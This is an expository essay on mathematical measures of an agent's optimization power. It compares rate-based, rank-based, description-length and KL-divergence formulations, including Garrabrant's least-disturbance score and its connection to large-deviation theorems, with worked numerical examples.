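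### Three ways of putting utilities into the score

In 2012 Altair looked for a formula for an agent that changes its expected utility over time, and set two requirements. The score should be positive when expected utility is rising and negative when it is falling. And a constant positive score should mean exponential growth, because Altair thought it natural for an optimizer to improve itself and so get better and better returns. The rate of change alone fails the second requirement, since a constant rate produces a straight line. Altair therefore divided it by the size of the expected utility, ignoring the sign:

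score = (rate of change of EU) / |EU|.

To compare a lottery L with the baseline, we can use [EU(L) − EU(baseline)] / |EU(baseline)|. With utilities from 0 to 7, X6 scores 2.5/3.5, or 0.71. If we represent the same preferences with utilities from 100 to 107, it scores 0.02. If we use utilities from −3.5 to 3.5, the score is undefined because the baseline's expected utility is zero.

Altair accepted this and suggested that utility has a natural zero after all, at the point where an agent has no resources and can do nothing. Nobody would put stubbing a toe at 1,000,000 and getting a car at 1,002,000. But adding the same number to every utility leaves an agent's choices unchanged, so its preferences between lotteries can't determine where the zero is. One commenter also rejected the requirement of exponential growth, arguing that it should take more and more optimization to keep utility growing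 exponentially.

MacDermott tried in 2023 to avoid the problem by measuring every utility from the worst outcome. The rank score depends on how much of the baseline's probability lies on outcomes at least as good as x. MacDermott replaced probability with expected utility above the worst outcome:

The score of an outcome x is −log₂ [ Σ p(y) · (u(y) − u(worst)) over outcomes y at least as good as x, divided by the same sum over all outcomes ], where p(y) is the probability of y and u(y) is its utility. The ratio in brackets is the share of expected utility, measured from the worst outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good as x.

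The utilities 0 to 7 add up to 28. X6 and X7 contribute 13 of that, so X6 scores log₂(28/13), or 1.11 bits. X7 scores 2 bits. Changing the zero or the unit of utility doesn't change these scores.

The formula fails in the case that motivated it. MacDermott wanted the second best of three outcomes to score more when it is almost as good as the best, but it scores 0 bits whatever its utility, because the worst outcome adds nothing to the sum and the other two always make up all of it. Averaging the scores over a lottery also brings back the old reversals. For example, the coin flip between X4 and X7 averages 1.17 bits, more than X6 scores.

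MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel reject the formula because it depends on outcomes that can't happen. It does depend on them: the lower the utility of an impossible outcome we add, the closer the formula comes to the original rank score, which doesn't depend on the utilities. They argue instead that a very low utility would make the score arbitrarily small. But if we add an impossible outcome worth −1,000, every real outcome is at least 1,000 above the worst, so all eight contribute nearly equal amounts and X6 rises from 1.11 bits to almost exactly 2.

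John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* starts from data compression. A good code has short strings for common messages, as Morse code has a single dot for the letter e. The best code for a given model uses −log₂ q bits for an outcome to which the model gives probability q. Wentworth chooses a model that gives high probabilities to the outcomes the agent likes:

q(x) = 2^u(x) / Σ 2^u(y), summed over all outcomes y.

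Good outcomes now have short descriptions. For somebody who wants a house, turning a pile of lumber into one shortens the description of the world. The average description length under a lottery L is

−Σ L(x) · log₂ q(x) = log₂ [Σ 2^u(y)] − EU(L),

so an agent that maximizes its expected utility also minimizes this length. With utilities 0 to 7, X7 takes 0.99 bits to describe, X6 takes 1.99 and the coin flip between X4 and X7 takes 2.49. The length is also the sum of the lottery's entropy and its KL divergence from q, which for the coin flip are 1 and 1.49 bits. Wentworth can therefore describe any such agent as making the world more predictable and more like a particular model.

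This is a neat way to interpret a utility function, but it doesn't supply a unit. The coin flip's description is half a bit longer than X6's only because its expected utility is half a unit lower. If we double all the utilities, the agent's preferences stay the same and the difference becomes a whole bit. Wentworth points out that any positive multiple of u gives another model that fits the same behaviour.

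### Six conditions and what they imply

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel then listed the properties they wanted a measure to have and worked out which formulas have them. For a finite set of outcomes, a given baseline and a given utility function, their measure F assigns a number to each lottery L.

1. Continuity: small changes in the baseline, the lottery or the utilities produce only small changes in the score.
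2. Invariance under positive scaling: multiplying all utilities by the same positive number doesn't change the score.
3. Invariance under translation: adding the same number to all utilities doesn't change it either.
4. Zero for unchanged expected utility: a lottery with the same expected utility as the baseline scores 0.
5. Strict monotonicity: a lottery with a higher expected utility has a higher score.
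6. Convex-linearity: if an agent gets L with probability t and M otherwise, its score is t · F(L) + (1 − t) · F(M).

The sixth condition holds exactly when a lottery's score is the average of its outcomes' scores. They included it for the analogy with entropy. They also had an informal seventh condition, that the measure be "interesting and not weird", which meant in particular that it shouldn't just be expected utility again.

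Their Proposition 1 shows that the first six conditions nearly rule out the seventh. Any measure that meets all six is the expectation of a rescaled utility function. To prove this, we can begin with convex-linearity. Every lottery is a mixture of certain outcomes, so if v(x) is the score for getting x for certain,

F(L) = Σ L(x) · v(x).

This is the formula for expected utility, with v as the utility function. By strict monotonicity, a lottery with a higher expected utility than another under u also has a higher one under v. Lotteries tied under u must also be tied under v. Suppose L and M were tied under u but L had the higher score. We could mix a little of the best outcome into M, so that it had a higher expected utility than L under u but still a lower score. (If M is already as good as possible, we can make L slightly worse instead.) This would contradict strict monotonicity, so u and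 v rank all lotteries the same way.

The uniqueness clause of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem now does most of the work. Utility functions that order all lotteries alike differ only by a positive affine transformation, so v = a·u + b for some positive a. The baseline must score 0, which makes b equal to −a · EU(baseline). That leaves

F(L) = a · [EU(L) − EU(baseline)].

The factor a can depend on the baseline and the agent's preferences, but not on L. It must halve when we double the utilities and stay the same when we add a constant. Conversely, any formula of this kind meets all six conditions if a varies continuously. (Strictly, we have to exclude agents that are indifferent between all outcomes. Shrinking the utilities towards zero leaves the score unchanged, but at zero every lottery must score 0, so no measure could be continuous there.)

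One choice for a is 1 divided by the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes, which gives X6 a score of 2.5/7, or 0.36. But adding an imaginary terrible outcome would shrink every score. Dividing by the standard deviation of utility under the baseline avoids this, and gives 0.87 for the coin flip between X4 and X7, 1.09 for X6 and 1.53 for X7. None of these scores is in bits. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel leave open that a subtler choice of a might be more interesting. Such a choice could help compare different agents or situations, but a is the same for everything one agent could have done, so it doesn't help compare that agent's lotteries.

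The average rank score meets the two invariance conditions and convex-linearity but fails the other three. The reversal that MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel found among three outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4 breaks strict monotonicity, and the baseline's positive score breaks the fourth condition. The score also fails continuity because it jumps at ties. If the utility of X5 rises gradually from 5 to 6, the score of X6 stays at 2 bits until the two utilities are equal, then drops abruptly to 1.42.

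### Difficulty and desirability

A commenter questioned the fourth and fifth conditions. Suppose someone who wants as much income as possible can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it, and the job pays more. Strict monotonicity requires the robbery to score lower, yet getting away with it may well take more optimization than getting the job. Perhaps the measure should depend on how difficult a result is to achieve rather than how desirable it is.

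The reply called this very reasonable but offered the opposing intuition that we may want to give credit only for useful optimization. A robber who neither enjoys the work nor makes much money from it isn't very impressive, however hard it was. The reply added, as an afterthought, that a result's desirability may indicate how many options a person had, since people try to get what they want and don't normally try to do what is difficult.

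A separate reply to another commenter accepted that both conditions could probably be dropped, but said that narrowing down the possible formulas would then require a conceptual argument about what the measure should capture. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, proposed a measure that combines the two ideas. Under it, an agent gets credit for a large change to the world only to the extent that the result required one.

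### Garrabrant's proposal

Garrabrant begins by measuring disturbance, which is how far an action moves the world from the baseline, whether for better or worse. The score is the smallest disturbance that could have produced a result at least as good, and any disturbance beyond that is wasted.

With KL divergence as the measure of disturbance, the score is

G(L) = the least D(M‖p) over all lotteries M with EU(M) ≥ EU(L),

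where p is the baseline and D(M‖p) = Σ M(x) · log₂ [M(x)/p(x)]. If outcomes come from M, this divergence is the average evidence, in bits, that each one provides for M over the baseline. A certain X7 has a divergence of log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel put the two lotteries in the divergence in the opposite order, as D(p‖M), which averages over the baseline. This makes little difference for most lotteries. X6, for example, would score 1.07 bits instead of 1.01. But X7 would score infinity, because the baseline gives positive probability to seven outcomes that are impossible when X7 is certain. D(M‖p) gives X7 the same 3 bits as the rank score, and it is the version whose score we can prove has a concrete meaning. Its drawback is that the score can change discontinuously. If X6 becomes exactly as good as X7, the score of X7 drops from 3 bits to 2.

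Finding the least divergence is a standard problem in information theory and statistical physics. In physics, expected energy usually takes the place of expected utility. As Belavkin (2010), in *Optimal measures and Markov transition kernels*, explains, the solutions form an exponential family. We get them by exponential tilting: multiply the baseline probability of each outcome by r^u(x) for some number r, then divide by the total Z so that the probabilities add up to 1:

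q(x) = p(x) · r^u(x) / Z, where Z = Σ p(y) · r^u(y).

If r is 1, q is the baseline. As r increases, probability moves towards the better outcomes, and we stop when the expected utility reaches the target, c.

For X6, the target is 6 and r is about 1.97, so each outcome is nearly twice as likely as the one below it. The tilted lottery gives X7 a probability of 49%, X6 25%, X5 13% and X4 7%, and the four worst outcomes share the remaining 6% or so. It has the same expected utility as a certain X6, but its divergence from the baseline is only 1.01 bits instead of 3.

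To see that no other lottery does better, take any lottery M with an expected utility of at least c. Since log₂ [q(x)/p(x)] is u(x) · log₂ r − log₂ Z, averaging it over M and over q gives

D(M‖p) = D(M‖q) + D(q‖p) + log₂ r · [EU(M) − c].

When r is at least 1, the first and last terms on the right can't be negative, so M is at least as far from the baseline as q is. Yu (2022), in *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory*, likens the case EU(M) = c to Pythagoras' theorem, with divergences in place of squared lengths.

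These are the results for the eight-outcome example:

| Lottery | Expected utility | Its own divergence from the baseline | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip between X0 and X7 | 3.5 | 2 | 0 |
| X4 | 4 | 3 | 0.03 |
| X5 | 5 | 3 | 0.32 |
| Coin flip between X4 and X7 | 5.5 | 2 | 0.60 |
| X6 | 6 | 3 | 1.01 |
| X7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

The coin flip between X0 and X7 is 2 bits from the baseline, but doing nothing has the same expected utility, so none of that change was needed and the score is 0. Every certain outcome is 3 bits from the baseline, but only X7 required all 3. If the commenter's robber disturbs the world a great deal for little money, the score is low because most of the disturbance was unnecessary.

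This score avoids several problems of the simplex-based score. Raising the chance of X7 from 99% to 99.9%, with X6 otherwise, adds only 0.07 bits, compared with 23 bits under the simplex-based score. Splitting X7 into two equally good versions has no effect if its baseline probability is divided between them, because tilting multiplies both by the same factor. Adding an imaginary outcome with no baseline probability doesn't affect the scores of the eight real outcomes either. But if an agent achieves something better than anything that could have happened without it, the score is infinite, as the rank score would be.

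The score doesn't measure effort. If pressing a button makes X7 certain, the agent scores 3 bits for pressing it.

### What a bit can buy

Conversely, we can ask how much expected utility an agent can gain from a given amount of divergence. In the eight-outcome example, the first bit raises expected utility from 3.5 to about 6.0, the second raises it to 6.7 and the third to 7. Jakšić (2018), in *Lectures on Entropy. Part I*, proves that the divergence needed for a further small improvement, in bits per unit of utility, is zero at the baseline and grows without limit as expected utility approaches its maximum. The total divergence stays finite.

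Ruslan Stratonovich and Boris Grishanin developed a theory of this kind of trade-off in the Soviet Union in the 1960s, which Belavkin (2014) reviews in *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information*. They asked how much a controller could improve its results with a limited amount of information about the system it controls. As the amount of information increases, the highest possible expected utility rises and the lowest falls, both more and more slowly.

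Belavkin joins the two curves into an S and suggests that they explain a well-known asymmetry. Most people prefer a sure $100 to a one-in-three chance of $300, but prefer a one-in-three chance of losing $300 to a sure loss of $100. The resemblance is weak evidence, because the curves describe what an agent can achieve with a given amount of information, and it doesn't follow that people value gains and losses in the same proportions.

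MacDermott and colleagues arrived at a close relative of Garrabrant's measure in 2024 when they asked how well a goal predicts a system's actions. When there is one decision to make, the most random policy at each level of expected utility is a tilted version of choosing uniformly at random. A tilted policy with factor r predicts the actions better than uniform choice by an average of

EU · log₂ r − log₂ Z,

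where EU is the expected utility the system actually achieves. Yu proves that the maximum of this expression over r equals the least divergence from the baseline at that expected utility. For a single decision, then, their score is Garrabrant's with actions in place of outcomes and random choice as the baseline. The mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits on both. The two differ for the mouse that always runs away, which scores 1 bit with MacDermott and colleagues but 0 by Garrabrant's formula.

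### Armstrong's utilities and the score for losses

On its own, Garrabrant's formula gives 0 bits to any lottery worse than the baseline, because the baseline needs no change to do as well. Strict monotonicity requires negative scores for such lotteries, and *Optimisation measures* suggests two ways to assign them.

The first method is to start from what the agent achieved, measure the smallest disturbance that would bring the world back to something as good as the baseline, and subtract it. In the notation above, the loss for a lottery L is the minimum of D(L‖M) over all lotteries M that are at least as good as the baseline. For X3, the minimizing M gives X3 with probability 7/8 and X7 with probability 1/8, so the loss is −log₂(7/8), or about 0.19 bits.

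The combined measure is not strictly monotonic, although MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel state that it is. Suppose a lottery gives the baseline with probability 5/6 and X0 otherwise. Its expected utility is 2.92, lower than the 3 for a certain X3. But its divergence from the baseline is only 0.11 bits, so its loss is at most 0.11 bits, and it scores higher than X3. This happens because the loss depends on the whole lottery L, not only on its expected utility. Reversing the divergence would be worse, because every certain outcome below the baseline would then have an infinite loss.

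Their second suggestion, in a footnote, treats a loss as the achievement of an agent with the opposite goal. The size of the loss is the smallest disturbance of the baseline that would produce something at least as bad. (The printed formula allows anything no better than the baseline, which would always make the loss 0, so they must have meant no better than what the agent achieved.) This works, and with utilities 0 to 7 the losses mirror the gains: X3 scores −0.03 bits, X2 −0.32, X1 −1.01 and X0 −3.

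With this version for losses, these are the scores for Armstrong's three sets of utilities:

| Utilities | Coin flip between X4 and X7 | X6 | X7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 0.60 | 1.01 | 3 |
| X7 raised to ten trillion | 0.60 | −0.19 | 3 |
| X7 at ten trillion, X6 at ten trillion minus 1 | 0.21 | 2.00 | 3 |

The order is right in every row. In the second row, the chance of X7 is practically all that matters. The coin flip raises it from 1/8 to 1/2, and the smallest change that does the same, which leaves the other seven outcomes equally likely, is 0.596 bits. The coin flip's score was 0.602 in the first row, so it hardly changes, although its expected utility has gone from 5.5 to five trillion. X6 now falls below the baseline, because getting it for certain means giving up a one-in-eight chance of ten trillion.

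In the third row, X6 and X7 are almost equally good. The coin flip raises the chance of getting one of them from 1/4 to 1/2, which is worth 0.21 bits, and getting X6 for certain raises it to 1. The smallest change that raises it to 1 splits the probability almost evenly between X6 and X7 and measures 2 bits, the same as the original rank score of X6.

Garrabrant's measure gives up convex-linearity but meets the other five conditions, except that continuity fails at ties. X4 and X7 score 0.03 and 3 bits, which average 1.52, but a coin flip between them scores 0.60. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel compare this to having entropy without information, since a lottery's score isn't the average of any quantity its outcomes have. As with the scores based on the simplex, we also have to use the probabilities at the time the agent acts, because the score would change once we saw how the coin landed.

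In a comment, they mention replacing convex-linearity with convexity, which would let a mixture score less than the average of its parts but never more. Garrabrant's formula for gains already has this property.

### The rank score over many repetitions

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel note that measures other than KL divergence could be used for disturbance. The best argument for KL divergence is that it connects Garrabrant's score to Yudkowsky's.

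Suppose an agent faces n independent copies of the eight-outcome example and cares about its total utility. We can rank all the combined results by their totals and apply the original rank score to them. An agent that secures the same lottery L in every copy can expect a total of n · EU(L), and when n is large its actual total will almost certainly be close to this in proportion. Its rank score per copy is therefore about

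(1/n) · −log₂ P(the baseline's total is at least n · EU(L)).

As n grows, this number approaches G(L) for every lottery at least as good as the baseline. This is Harald Cramér's theorem about the averages of many random quantities, as Yu states it.

We can see why by counting. The number of sequences of n outcomes in which the outcomes occur with frequencies M is roughly 2 to the power n · H(M), where H(M) is the entropy of M in bits. Under the baseline, each sequence has probability 2 to the power −3n. So the chance that the baseline produces these frequencies is roughly

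2 to the power −n · [3 − H(M)],

and 3 − H(M) is exactly D(M‖p) for a uniform baseline. A similar result holds for other baselines and is known as Sanov's theorem. *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) presents it and Cramér's theorem as the first of their kind in the study of very improbable events.

For the baseline's average utility to reach 6, the outcome frequencies have to match some lottery with an expected utility of at least 6. There are many of these, but when n is large, the one closest to the baseline is so much more likely than the rest that it determines how fast the probability shrinks. *Sample Path Large Deviations for Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (2015) explains Cramér's theorem in the same way. The tilted lottery is the closest one, so if the baseline does average 6 over a very long run, about 49% of the outcomes will almost certainly be X7, 25% X6, and so on.

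The table shows the rank score per copy for different numbers of copies.

| Lottery secured in every copy | 1 copy | 2 copies | 10 copies | 100 copies | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip between X0 and X7 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0 |
| X5 | 1.42 | 1.05 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Coin flip between X4 and X7 | 2 | 1.34 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| X6 | 2 | 1.71 | 1.25 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| X7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

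A commenter on MacDermott's first attempt had proposed the measure in the first column, which is the probability that the baseline produces an outcome at least as good as the lottery's expected utility. It gives the coin flip between X4 and X7 the same score as a certain X6, because no single outcome has a utility between 5.5 and 6. With two copies, the totals to reach are 11 and 12, and the scores differ. Yu's proof also shows that the rank score per copy is never below the limit, for any number of copies.

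The theorem shows how a score built from ranks can depend on utilities. Each combined result is certain, so a ranking is enough to score it, but ranking the results by their totals requires knowing which mix of copies of X4 and X7 is worth as much as the same number of copies of X5 or X6. For an agent that acts only once, or that doesn't care about a total, the repetitions are hypothetical, so the score is better understood as a least disturbance than as a measure of how surprising the agent's result is.

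The theorem also bears on the question that MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel considered most promising to pursue. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, required the information in two independent events to be the sum of the information in each. They wanted a similar rule for optimization but hadn't worked out how to state it. Garrabrant's score gives a partial answer for identical copies. An agent that reaches X6 in two copies scores 2.01 bits for the pair, exactly twice its score for one, while the rank score of the pair was 3.4 bits instead of 4. If the agent reaches X6 in one copy and X4 in the other, it scores only 0.65 bits, less than the 1.04 bits we get by adding the scores for the two copies, because averaging 5 in both would have been an easier way to reach the same total.

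They also suggested that the score for going from one lottery to a third might be the score for going from the first to a second plus the score for going from the second to the third. The scores here don't sum that way. Going from the baseline to an expected utility of 5 takes 0.32 bits. With the tilted lottery that achieves this as the new baseline, going on to 6 takes another 0.23 bits, for a total of 0.55. Going from the original baseline to 6 in one step takes 1.01 bits. The second step scores lower when we measure it from the improved baseline, because good outcomes are already more likely there without any further effort by the agent.
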